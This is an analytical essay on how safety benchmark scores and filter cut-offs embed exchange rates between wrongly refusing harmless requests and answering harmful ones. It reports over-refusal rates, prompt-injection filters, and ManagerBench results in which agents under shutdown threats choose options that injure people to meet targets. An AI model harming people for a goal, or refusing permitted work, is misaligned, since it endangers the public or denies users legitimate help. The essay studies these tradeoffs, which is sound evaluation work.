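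The number of requests flagged varies between systems, so the weights vary too. Suppose the cautious and permissive systems each receive 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The cautious one blocks 1,087, which gives recall a weight of 8%. The permissive one blocks 169, which gives recall a weight of 37%. Their F1 scores are 0.16 and 0.52, with implied λs of 11 and 2.8. Hand and Christen argue that the relative importance of the two measures should depend on the problem and the user, and that using F1 in effect means judging each system by a different standard. They would accept comparisons between systems that flag the same number of items, and a team comparing filters could meet that condition by adjusting the cut-offs.

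The generalised score Fβ lets the user choose how much more recall matters than precision. This choice sets only the minimum exchange rate, and the actual rate rises as the filter's score falls. The same algebra gives λ = (1 + β²)/Fβ − 1, so with β at 2, λ is 4 for a perfect filter and 9 for one that scores 0.5.

*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the measure to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on information retrieval. Van Rijsbergen chose the harmonic mean because a person searching for documents will at some point refuse to give up more precision for more recall. Searchers also don't care how many irrelevant documents the system correctly left out. Both assumptions are reasonable for a library search. Christen and colleagues find little justification for using the measure where relevant and irrelevant items both matter, and report that many researchers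 either give no reason for choosing it or say only that others in their field use it. Most of a safety filter's useful work is correctly letting people through, and F1 doesn't count those decisions.

### Averages that reward balance

Many benchmarks measure safety and helpfulness separately and then combine them. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, explain their choice more fully than most. They rank models on safety and on general performance, and they compare three formulas. A simple average, they point out, rewards a developer who raises one score and neglects the other as much as one who raises both. A root mean square has the same weakness. They chose a score based on the distance from the ideal point, where both components are 1:

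1 − √[((1 − S)² + (1 − U)²)/2].

Under this formula a point of S is worth (1 − S)/(1 − U) points of U, so the component with more room for improvement counts for more. The harmonic mean, 2SU/(S + U), also gives more weight to the lower component, and a point of S is worth (U/S)² points of U. The table applies these formulas to a system with S at 0.9 and U at 0.5, and compares its score with that of a balanced system at 0.7 on both, which would score 0.70 under every formula.

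| Score | Formula for r | r at S = 0.9, U = 0.5 | Score at S = 0.9, U = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Root mean square | S/U | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| Harmonic mean | (U/S)² | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Distance to ideal | (1 − S)/(1 − U) | 0.2 | 0.64 |

Li and colleagues were right to reject the root mean square, which rewards imbalance. Adding a point to the higher component raises the composite score more than adding a point to the lower one.

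In *Libra-Leaderboard*, U is a model's performance on tests of general ability, and over-refusal is one of four parts of the safety score. The overall score therefore sets an exchange rate between safety and ability, and the safety score sets a second one between harmful compliance and over-refusal.

In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to look up safety rules only when needed. They score the results by the harmonic mean of safety, willingness to answer harmless prompts, and reasoning ability, because it penalises very low scores. In a model with 4 billion parameters, their training algorithm beats the standard one on this measure by 89.82 to 89.21. It wins because of its higher reasoning score (79.06 against 76.49), while the standard algorithm is slightly safer (99.08 against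 98.87) and wrongly refuses fewer prompts (4.42% against 6.00%). If safety and reasoning count equally, the standard algorithm is better for anyone who thinks a one-point drop in over-refusal is worth more than about 1.5 points of reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran each safety test only once, so differences this small may be noise.

The harmonic mean and the distance score give similar rates in the table, but they diverge for good systems. For the new model, with S at 98.87 and U at 94.00, a point of safety is worth 0.90 points of U under the harmonic mean and 0.19 under the distance score. The distance score's rate depends on the ratio of missed harmful requests to refused harmless ones, so when few misses are left, removing them barely improves the score. If a system missed 0.1% of harmful requests and refused 5% of harmless ones, a point of safety would be worth only 0.02 points of U.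 A developer who cares about rare catastrophic answers would want safety to be worth more as misses become rarer.

Training rewards also contain exchange rates. Wang and colleagues give a model 1.5 points for a safe response to a harmful prompt and nothing for an unsafe one. On a sensitive but harmless prompt, the model loses 1 point for refusing. This implies a λ of 1.5 and a threshold of 40%. The rate may have little effect on training, though, because the algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread, which largely cancels any multiplier that applies to a whole class of prompts. The mix of training prompts, about two harmful ones for every five sensitive ones, probably matters more than the 1.5.

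### ManagerBench

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests how AI agents choose between meeting an operational goal and avoiding harm. The agent acts as a manager with a target, such as a higher crop yield, and has to pick one of two options. In 1,428 scenarios, one option meets the target but harms people, for instance by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and the other is safe but misses the target. Each scenario describes the harm as statistically small and hard to trace, adds pressure such as a threat to shut the system down, and mentions that competitors already take the harmful option.

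Another 1,012 scenarios are controls, in which meeting the target damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. An agent that gives up its target to protect the furniture makes a mistake much like over-refusal. "Harm avoidance" is the share of the human scenarios in which the agent picks the safe option, and "control pragmatism" is the share of the control scenarios in which it meets the target. Refusing to choose counts as a failure in either set. The overall MB-Score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages.

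Simhi and colleagues ran the test in August and September 2025. The last column below applies the formula (U/S)² to their results.

| Model | Harm avoidance (S) | Control pragmatism (U) | MB-Score | Points of U that a point of S is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.86 | 98.32 | 12.83 | 205 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 20.52 | 97.43 | 33.90 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.05 | 97.33 | 60.65 | 4.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 56.02 | 84.58 | 67.40 | 2.3 |
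| Gemini-2.5-Pro, limited thinking | 34.31 | 48.42 | 40.16 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87.46 | 44.07 | 58.61 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 88.73 | 41.50 | 56.55 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.87 | 12.85 | 22.66 | 0.018 |

One point of pragmatism is worth about 56 points of harm avoidance for Claude Sonnet 4, but only about 1/205 of a point for Qwen-3-8B. The rates in the column differ by a factor of more than 11,000, although the scenarios and harms were the same for every model.

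These rates apply to very small changes and shift as the scores move. If Claude Sonnet 4's pragmatism rose by a full point, from 12.85 to 13.85, its harm avoidance could fall from 95.87 to about 62.3 with no change in its MB-Score. The model would then damage objects in 10 more scenarios and harm people in about 480 more. For Qwen-3-8B, a one-point rise in harm avoidance, which means harming people in about 14 fewer scenarios, would make up for a fall in pragmatism from 98.3 to about 34.8.

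The rate can also change for a single model when its instructions change. When Simhi and colleagues added a line telling models to achieve their goal because nothing else mattered, Gemini-2.5-Pro's harm avoidance fell from 56.02 to 0.70 and its pragmatism rose to 99.31. This raised the value of a point of harm avoidance from 2.3 points of pragmatism to about 20,000.

The designers had a good reason to use a harmonic mean. A model that always chose the safe option would be useless as a manager, and one that always met its target would be dangerous. Each would get 50 from a simple average and zero from the harmonic mean. With a simple average, developers have an incentive to perfect the easier component and ignore the other, and a harmonic mean removes most of that incentive. Researchers also don't have to agree on λ, which is convenient when they don't know where the model will be used. Simhi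 and colleagues also publish both components and the difference between them, so readers can apply their own rate. A fixed rate would put the models in a different order.

But the harmonic mean also gives low scores to models that are not useless extremes. A model that chose at random would get 50 on both components and an MB-Score of 50, higher than four of the eight entries in the table, including Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 chose to harm people in about 4% of the human scenarios, while the random model would do so in half of them. Few people choosing a manager would prefer the random model on safety grounds, and they cannot adjust the score to reflect how much safety matters.

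Whether a varying rate makes sense depends on how the harms add up. Van Rijsbergen's searcher gets less use from the eleventh relevant document than from the first, but harm to people doesn't usually diminish this way. If an agent injures workers on 100 farms, the hundredth injury is about as bad as the first, which supports a constant λ. Helpfulness may be different. A manager that meets its target in only 13% of easy cases may be so frustrating that nobody uses it, and then its safe behavior protects no one. That would justify valuing pragmatism more highly when it is very low, but not the particular rate (U/S)², which depends only on the model's two scores and would be the same if the injuries in the scenarios were deaths.

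### A score for each answer

CoSA-Score combines safety and helpfulness one response at a time. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to evaluate models that follow each customer's written safety rules. One judge rates how helpful a response is, from 0 to 1, and another decides whether it is safe under the rules. A safe response adds its helpfulness h to the total, and an unsafe one subtracts it. A refusal has no helpfulness, so it counts as zero. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) also uses the measure, with three models voting on safety and two rating helpfulness.

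Suppose an answer has probability p of being unsafe and the same helpfulness, h, either way. The expected value of answering is then (1 − p)h − ph, which is positive when p is below 50%. The threshold probability is therefore 50% and λ is 1, as with accuracy.

A small example shows how permissive this is. In a set of 100 requests, 10 are harmful, and every answer has a helpfulness of 0.8. A system that answers everything scores (90 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.8)/100, or 0.64. A system that refuses all the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones scores 70 × 0.8/100, or 0.56. The first system scores higher even though it helps with every harmful request, because the second refuses two harmless requests for each harmful one.

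If the answers differ in helpfulness, λ is the helpfulness of the unsafe answer divided by that of the safe one. Scaling the penalty this way makes some sense, because detailed instructions for a crime are more dangerous than vague ones. But it works badly for responses whose harm depends little on their usefulness. An insult that a judge rates 0.1 for helpfulness receives a penalty of only 0.1, so one good answer rated 0.9 offsets nine such insults.

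CoSA-Score is closer to net benefit than any of the averages. Answering corresponds to treatment, safe answers to true positives, and unsafe answers to false positives. Refusing everything scores zero, just as treating nobody does. The weight on unsafe answers is 1, but replacing the −1 for an unsafe answer with −λ would let users specify any other rate without changing the rest of the method.

### The mix of test items

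The exchange rate depends on the benchmark's mix of safe and unsafe items as well as on the score's formula. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that any single number for over-refusal and harmful compliance includes a judgment about how bad each error is relative to the other and an assumption about how common unsafe requests are. Permissive models score better when most items are safe, and cautious models score better when most are unsafe.

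The cautious and permissive systems are an example of this. The cautious system has a 3% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, while the permissive system has rates of 30% and 1%. The cautious system has higher accuracy only if more than 25% of the test items are harmful. Under F1, the threshold is about 18%. Whoever assembles the test can therefore determine which system scores higher by choosing how many prompts of each kind to include, and may do so by accident, since researchers often use whatever prompts they can find. Balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean of S and U avoid this problem because they don't depend on the number of items of each kind. The base rate still matters when someone applies the ranking to real traffic.

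Reynolds prefers to report the two errors separately. A decision-maker may then specify how bad each error would be and the base rate for a particular deployment, but Reynolds regards this as a new use of the results that needs its own evidence.

The share of harmful items in a set of records depends on what counts as one item. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) re-examined a dataset built from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. The dataset contains 731 individual agent steps, 525 labelled unsafe and 206 labelled safe. They come from 197 interactions, 72 harmful and 125 benign. Unsafe steps are 72% of all steps, but harmful interactions are 37% of all interactions, because harmful interactions average 7.3 steps and benign ones 1.65.

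TS-Guard, a model that checks each step before an agent takes it, has an F1 of .902 when every step counts equally. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave every interaction equal weight instead, its F1 fell to .719, while its balanced accuracy rose slightly, from .754 to .776.

The guard's decisions were the same in both calculations. Based on the published accuracy figures, its catch rate for unsafe items is about 97% under either weighting, and its false-alarm rate is about 46% by steps and 42% by interactions. Nearly all of the fall in F1 therefore comes from the larger share of safe items. The implied exchange rate also fell, from about 3.1 points on the false-alarm rate per point on the catch rate by steps to about 1.0 by interactions.

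Although the guard's F1 falls when each interaction gets equal weight, its lead over the default policy of flagging every step as unsafe grows from .066 to .184. That policy requires no judgment, yet it scores .836 under the original weighting, against the guard's .902. With equal weight for each interaction, it scores only about .535.

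## Net benefit for refusals and safety filters

Net benefit applies to refusals with little change. A harmful request corresponds to the disease, and blocking it corresponds to treatment. B is the harm that a correct block prevents, and H is what an innocent person loses when the system refuses them. B can be smaller than the harm the request could lead to, because someone who is refused may rephrase the question or find the answer elsewhere, just as a drug may prevent only some heart attacks.

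Let Miss and FA be the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The system blocks harmful requests that make up π(1 − Miss) of the traffic, and harmless ones that make up (1 − π)FA. So

net benefit = π(1 − Miss) − (1 − π) × FA/λ.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) gives the medical formula in the same form, but uses error rates and the share of sick patients instead of counts.

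The weighted total of errors, per request and counted in wrongful refusals, is

cost = (1 − π) × FA + πλ × Miss.

Net benefit equals π − cost/λ, so the two formulas rank systems identically, as they do for clinical tests. But allowing everything scores zero only under net benefit, so a negative net benefit means the operator would do better with no filter.

Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. The cautious system blocks 97 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones, while the permissive system blocks 70 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones. The table gives each system's net benefit, multiplied by 10,000.

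| Policy | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 |
| Permissive system | 60 | 69 |
| Cautious system | −2 | 87 |
| Block everything | −890 | 1 |

At a λ of 10, the cautious system is slightly worse than having no filter. Comparing only the two systems would not show this.

Dividing the cost by (1 − π) leaves a simpler quantity to minimise:

FA + k × Miss, where k = λπ/(1 − π).

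Here k is the number of points on the false-alarm rate that one point on the miss rate is worth. It is the same as the r of a composite score, except that the operator calculates it from λ and π instead of taking it from the score's formula. Allowing everything gives a loss of k and blocking everything gives a loss of 1, so a filter does better than either when k lies between FA/(1 − Miss) and (1 − FA)/Miss. These limits are Hoessly's two conditions for decision curves, written in terms of error rates.

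### Nine moderators and two defaults

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven public safety benchmarks into a single task. A model reads an item, such as a prompt, a dialogue or a statement about a group of people, and decides whether to flag it as unsafe. Each benchmark supplies about 200 items, half of them harmful. Hu tested six open general-purpose models and added three others for reference. The last column of the table, which is not in Hu's paper, shows the result of applying the two limits above to the published rates.

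| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Beats both defaults when k is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini (reference) | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.08 and 3.8 |
| gpt-5.4-mini (reference) | 9.7% | 19.4% | 0.12 and 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.21 and 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.20 and 3.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reference) | 16.5% | 20.8% | 0.21 and 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.20 and 9.4 |
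| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.29 and 9.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.45 and 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.92 and 2.0 |

Hu uses the cost formula above to find the open model with the lowest cost for different values of π and λ. Qwen2.5-32B is best in most cases, including when the two errors count equally. OLMo-2-7B is best when at most 5% of items are harmful, and Gemma-2-9B only when harmful content is common and missing it counts heavily. Hu concludes that no moderator is best for every deployment.

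Hu's comparison leaves out the two default policies. The next table, newly calculated from Hu's rates, adds them, along with the three reference models. If half of all items are harmful, as in the test, λ equals k.

| Cheapest policy | k | λ if 1% of items are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | below 0.08 | below 7.5 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.08 to 0.73 | 7.5 to 72 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.73 to 0.83 | 72 to 82 |
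| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.83 to 7.2 | 82 to 710 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 to 9.7 | 710 to 961 |
| Block everything | above 9.7 | above 961 |

The base rate matters as much as λ. An operator who would accept 20 wrongful flags to catch one harmful item should use gpt-4.1-mini if 1% of items are harmful, and block everything if half are.

OLMo-2-7B is never the policy with the lowest weighted error. If 5% of 10,000 items are harmful and both kinds of error count equally, OLMo-2-7B makes about 1,200 errors and Qwen2.5-32B makes 1,810, but allowing everything results in only 500. More generally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error among the open models only when k is below 0.19, and allowing everything does better than OLMo-2-7B until k reaches 0.21. Between 0.21 and 1.7, OLMo-2-7B does better than either allowing or blocking everything, but Qwen2.5-32B has a lower weighted error throughout that range.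 The two OpenAI models make fewer errors of both kinds than OLMo-2-7B, so they do better at every exchange rate.

Some of the boundaries in the table are uncertain. With about 700 harmful and 700 harmless items, most rates have a standard error of 1 to 2 percentage points. Within its narrow range, gpt-5.4-mini leads by at most 0.4 points, so its row could easily be noise. Gemma-2-9B has a row because its miss rate is lower than Qwen2.5-32B's, but only by 1.2 points.

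The wording of the question also affects the error rates. The models chose A to flag an item or B to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo-2-7B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark of everyday moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. The results in OLMo-2-7B's row therefore depend on the particular prompt as well as the model.

Hu also tested four dedicated filters, leaving out the moral judgments because such filters aren't meant to make them. On the remaining six benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5%, and WildGuard had 13.1% and 10.9%. When the filters are compared with Hu's six open models on the same benchmarks, allowing everything is best up to a k of 0.07, Llama Guard 3 from there to 0.35, and WildGuard to about 3.2, where Qwen2.5-32B becomes best. ShieldGemma 9B has the lowest false-alarm rate of the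 four, 3.8%, but misses half of the harmful items and is never the best option. WildGuard's result may overstate its accuracy, because its training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also concludes that no single filter is best, in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. It recommends permissive filters for social platforms and consumer chat and restrictive ones for clinical tools and child safety, but doesn't quantify either. Its headline ranking averages F1 over three test sets, one of which is about 7% toxic and another 44% unsafe. For a filter with an F1 of 0.8 on both, the implied k is 0.11 on the first and 1.2 on the second. The best moderator in the table above differs between those two values, so the average combines conflicting recommendations.

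### Test items and ordinary traffic

Test items are often harder than ordinary requests, and a filter's error rates can differ greatly between the two. In *PGuard* (2026), researchers at Alibaba ran several filters on both kinds. In its strict mode, Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 12.9% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but only 0.4% of the queries in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. If the filter catches 90% of harmful requests and 1% of requests are harmful, then with the XSTest rate it is better than no filter only when λ is above 14, while with the Alpaca rate a λ of 0.5 is enough.

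Real conversations can be as difficult as test items, though. The same filter flagged 13.0% of the queries in WildChat, a set of real chats with an AI system. *PGuard* treats these queries as benign, but if some were harmful, part of the 13.0% would be correct blocks. The filters also rank differently on WildChat than on OR-Bench. YuFeng-XGuard flagged 0.3% of the safe prompts from OR-Bench, the fewest of any filter, but 10.3% of the WildChat queries. WildGuard flagged 8.6% of the OR-Bench prompts and 5.5% of the WildChat queries. Someone who chose between these two filters by their OR-Bench results could pick the one that blocks more real queries.

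Miss rates don't carry over reliably between benchmarks either. ShieldGemma 9B missed half of Hu's harmful items and raised few false alarms. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason step by step before answering, the ShieldGemma filters had far more false alarms than misses. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter version blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries and only 1.3% of benign ones. Model size and the scope of each test probably explain some of these differences. Hu notes that ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and that the filter missed most of the harmful items in a benchmark covering a much wider range.

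The base rate depends on whether the filter reads prompts or responses. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), human annotators labelled 17.1% of prompts and 2.9% of responses as harmful, across 5,000 grading decisions for each. For the same λ, k is therefore about seven times lower for a filter that reads responses. An automated grader of the responses caught 70 of the 146 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 233 harmless ones. Blocking the responses it flagged would be better than blocking none if λ is above 233/70, or about 3.3. Blocking every response would be better still if λ is above about 61.

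### From a score to a cut-off

Many filters give a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off. If the score is the true probability that a request is harmful, the best cut-off is the threshold probability, which is 0.1 when λ is 9. The usual cut-off of 0.5 suits an operator who thinks the two errors are equally bad.

Raw scores from language models are rarely true probabilities. Hu compared the probability each model gave its chosen answer with how often that answer was right. All six open models were overconfident. The average gap, known as the expected calibration error, ranged from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gaps were smaller when the models rated their own confidence from 1 to 10, but a ten-point scale is too coarse for an operator who needs to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

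A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. Hu chose the best T for each model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Gemma-2-9B, with a T of 6.2, the error fell from 0.169 to 0.037.

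Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't make a model better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. It also leaves the moderators' decisions unchanged, as Hu writes, but only because they flag items at 50%, the one score that scaling doesn't move. At any other cut-off, decisions can change. For Gemma-2-9B, scaling turns a raw score of 1% into 32%. An operator with a λ of 9 would let that item through on the raw score and block it on the scaled one. To make the same decisions with raw scores as with scaled ones, the operator would need a raw cut-off of about one in a million.

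Even the scaled scores don't suit most deployments, because Hu fitted them to items of which half were harmful. An item that looks 50% likely to be harmful in such a set is much less likely to be harmful in traffic where only 1% is. To correct for this, the operator multiplies the odds s/(1 − s) by π/(1 − π), where s is the score on the balanced test. The request should be blocked if the corrected odds are above 1/λ, which simplifies to

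s > 1/(1 + k).

With a λ of 9 and a base rate of 1%, k is 0.09 and the cut-off on the balanced scale is 92%. An operator who forgot the correction and used 10% would in effect apply a λ of 891. The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful requests differs between the test and the deployment, and that the harmful and harmless requests themselves are similar in both. Evidence from different test sets suggests that this assumption is often doubtful.

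Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, show that a safety filter's scores can be far from probabilities. They tested filters on prompts and responses in English and seven South-East Asian languages, and tried a range of cut-offs for three of the filters. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest at a cut-off of around 0.1. They conclude that the standard cut-off of 0.5 is often a poor choice and makes filters look worse than they are.

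But their result doesn't show that 0.1 is the right cut-off elsewhere. Lipton and colleagues proved that, if scores are calibrated, the cut-off that maximizes F1 equals half the maximum F1. Two of the benchmark's three parts contain roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful items, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about two thirds on those parts. With calibrated scores, the best cut-off would therefore be at least about one third. A peak near 0.1 is a sign that the scores are too low. Recalibration would correct them, and the operator could then choose a cut-off from λ and π.

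By contrast, the third model, Gemma-3 27B, gave nearly the same results whatever the cut-off, and it tended to flag too much. Tasawong and colleagues also found that the models seldom gave middling scores to sensitive items, even though human annotators had found them ambiguous. An operator who wants to apply a particular exchange rate needs scores that vary around the cut-off, which a model doesn't provide if nearly all its scores are extreme.

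A filter calibrated on one dataset may be poorly calibrated on another. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) covers filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI application reads. Lan, Kaul and colleagues fitted a temperature for Prompt Guard 2, a small open filter, on 2,000 examples and tested it on 47,611 others. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.571, which is still very large. They also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer sets and was trained to give calibrated answers. Its calibration error was 0.541, and it missed 65% of the attacks at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

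### Cut-offs for the whole system

A filter's best cut-off also depends on the model behind it. Blocking a harmful request is useful only if the model would have answered it, so the relevant miss rate is the one for requests the model doesn't refuse on its own. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives evidence that a filter can catch a much smaller share of these requests than of harmful requests overall. The filter Llama Guard 3 caught 11% of 168 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, in the mildest of three wordings. It caught 22.1% of the requests that the model Gemma 4 refused, but only 2 of the 91 that Gemma 4 answered (2.2%). The difference was much smaller for another filter, WildGuard, which caught 67.5% of the refused requests and 63.7% of the answered ones.

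Multiplying the miss rates of a model and its filter underestimates the miss rate of the whole system when the filter is weakest on the harmful requests that the model answers. If the model answers 10% of harmful requests and the filter lets through 20% of all harmful requests, the product is 2%, but the system could let through well over that.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a complete system in which Jev screened prompts for a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless XSTest prompts. In the simplest arrangement, Jev scored each prompt and blocked those at or above a cut-off. A three-tier version sent prompts scoring below 0.3 straight to the model and blocked those scoring 0.9 or more. For prompts in between, the model wrote a response and Jev checked it before release. This middle tier resembles the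 range between Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Jev, cut-off 0.5 | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Jev, cut-off 0.765 | 33 (4.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| Three tiers | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |

On the test set, lowering the cut-off from 0.765 to 0.5 stops 16 more harmful answers and refuses 17 more harmless prompts. But 74% of the test prompts are harmful. In a deployment where 1% of requests are harmful, the same change in error rates would cause about 303 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented. An operator whose λ is below that should prefer 0.765. The three-tier version is worse than a single cut-off of 0.765 at any exchange rate, because it refuses as many harmless prompts and answers more harmful ones.

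In the three-tier version, the check on responses stopped seven responses to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones, but if 1% of traffic were harmful, it would wrongly refuse roughly 244 prompts for each harmful one it stopped. Tuning the thresholds improved the three-tier version slightly, but the gain disappeared when Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

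In the same exercise, thresholds chosen to refuse no more than 10% of the harmless prompts in the first group refused 14% in the second, so even a carefully tuned threshold can be unreliable. The figures for harmful answers are too high because the study counted every response that wasn't a refusal as harmful. In a manual check of 40 such responses from the model alone, six were safe.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that the cut-off with the best F1 was 0.60 for Jev's judgments of the prompts and 0.74 for the final outcome, after the model had also had a chance to refuse. Part of the difference comes from the measures, because the first is F1 for harmful prompts only and the second averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. But one would also expect a higher cut-off for a complete system. The model refused 193 of the harmful prompts by itself, so blocking them doesn't improve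 the final score, while the filter's false alarms still count in full.

Neither cut-off comes from a stated exchange rate. The best F1 for prompts was 0.971, which implies a λ of about 1.06 on the test set. Where 1% of requests are harmful, the implied λ is about 300, and an operator who copied the cut-off of 0.60 would be accepting roughly that rate.

Lan and colleagues did state their costs: 1 for a wrongful block, 100 for a missed attack, and 0.5 for sending an input to a second model for review. With a perfect reviewer, these costs would justify reviewing any input with a probability of attack between 0.5% and 50%. But the actual reviewer, GPT-5.5, blocked 98.6% of the harmless examples in the calibration set, because Lan and colleagues had set its cut-off very low to avoid missing attacks.

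They then looked for the point where each combination of filter and reviewer missed no more than 1% of attacks. All three had to send more than 91% of inputs to the reviewer, at a total cost of between 1.35 and 1.39 per input. Blocking everything would have cost 0.118, because only 11.8% of the inputs were harmless. The misses alone cost more than 0.8 per input, so a 1% miss rate was too high for these costs. Lan and colleagues describe the costs as illustrative and warn against applying the result to real deployments, where attacks are presumably much rarer. Even so, including the default policy of blocking everything would have shown that none of the three combinations was worth using on that mix.

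### Limits on one error, and the missing decision curves

A team that doesn't want to choose λ can cap the rate of one error and minimise the other. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) evaluates its filter this way, setting each model's cut-off so that it flags no more than 5% of safe items. Iris Content Guard and a DeepSeek model have almost the same F1 on requests (88.8% and 88.5%), but at the 5% limit Iris Content Guard catches 78.6% of harmful requests and the DeepSeek model catches 46.6%.

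The limit still doesn't show whether either filter is worth using. If 1% of requests are harmful, Iris Content Guard at the 5% limit on false alarms is better than no filter only when λ is above 6.3, and the DeepSeek model only when λ is above 10.6. At a λ of 5, neither is worth using at this limit, though a stricter one might make one of the filters worthwhile.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) limits the other error, missed harmful items, by choosing the most permissive cut-off that misses none in its test data. This treats λ as infinite, and the guarantee covers only the items tested. The test data included 100 harmful records, and a filter that catches all of them could still miss up to about 3% of similar ones.

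A decision curve would show net benefit at every exchange rate, alongside both default policies. Such curves seem to be almost unknown outside medicine, and there appears to be no published example for refusals or safety filters. Hu's map of the cheapest moderator comes close but omits the default policies. *DATUM* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language models' spatial reasoning, includes one default in a similar plot. The plot shows how the expected cost of several automated methods increases as the cost of an error rises from 1 to 200 times that of a manual review, with a flat line for reviewing everything manually. The paper's proposed system remains cheaper than full manual review at higher error costs than its rivals do.

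Anyone could draw decision curves for Hu's six open models, because Hu released the decision and score for every item. The curves might change the verdict on OLMo-2-7B, because its 54% miss rate comes from a fixed cut-off of 50%, whereas a decision curve would vary the cut-off with the exchange rate. One reason to doubt this is that OLMo-2-7B's confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. When Hu removed the half of the items about which each model was least confident, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, but OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

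## Where an exchange rate can come from

An operator who knows a filter's error rates and the base rate still needs the exchange rate, λ. People can state a value for λ when asked, and researchers can estimate one from the consequences of each error. Some organisations have also published policies or scoring rules that contain an exchange rate.

### Asking for a number

The urologist's rate of nine unneeded biopsies per cancer came from the question "How many men would you biopsy to find one high-grade cancer?" For refusals, the question could be "If many people send this request in the same words, how many would you turn away to stop one who means harm?" An answer of 50 includes the harmful sender, so λ is 49 and the threshold probability is 2%.

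This question takes more background knowledge to answer than the urologist's. A urologist knows what a biopsy involves and what happens when a diagnosis comes late. Someone deciding about refusals has to know what harm the sender intends and what everyone else loses when they are refused. They also have to know how often a refusal prevents the harm, which is easy to overlook. A person who would turn away 1,000 people if every correct refusal saved a life should turn away only about 100 if nine out of ten poisoners would find the answer elsewhere.

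A single exchange rate is hard to defend, because nobody can show that 49 is right and 60 is wrong. The urologist that Vickers and colleagues describe avoids this problem by using a range whose ends come from ordinary practice. Ordinary practice can also set limits on the rate for refusals. Shops sell kitchen knives to adults without asking why they want them. If one buyer in 100,000 intended to stab someone, selling to everyone would imply a λ below 99,999 for requests about as dangerous as a knife. This limit is loose, but it rules out the view that any risk, however small, justifies a refusal.

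A range of exchange rates is often enough to choose between two systems. When 1% of requests are harmful, the break-even rate between the cautious and permissive systems is 33. If managers' answers range from 40 to 400, they should all choose the cautious system, even though they disagree by a factor of ten. If their answers range from 10 to 100, they still have to decide whether they would accept more than 33 wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful answer, but that is easier than deciding what λ should be.

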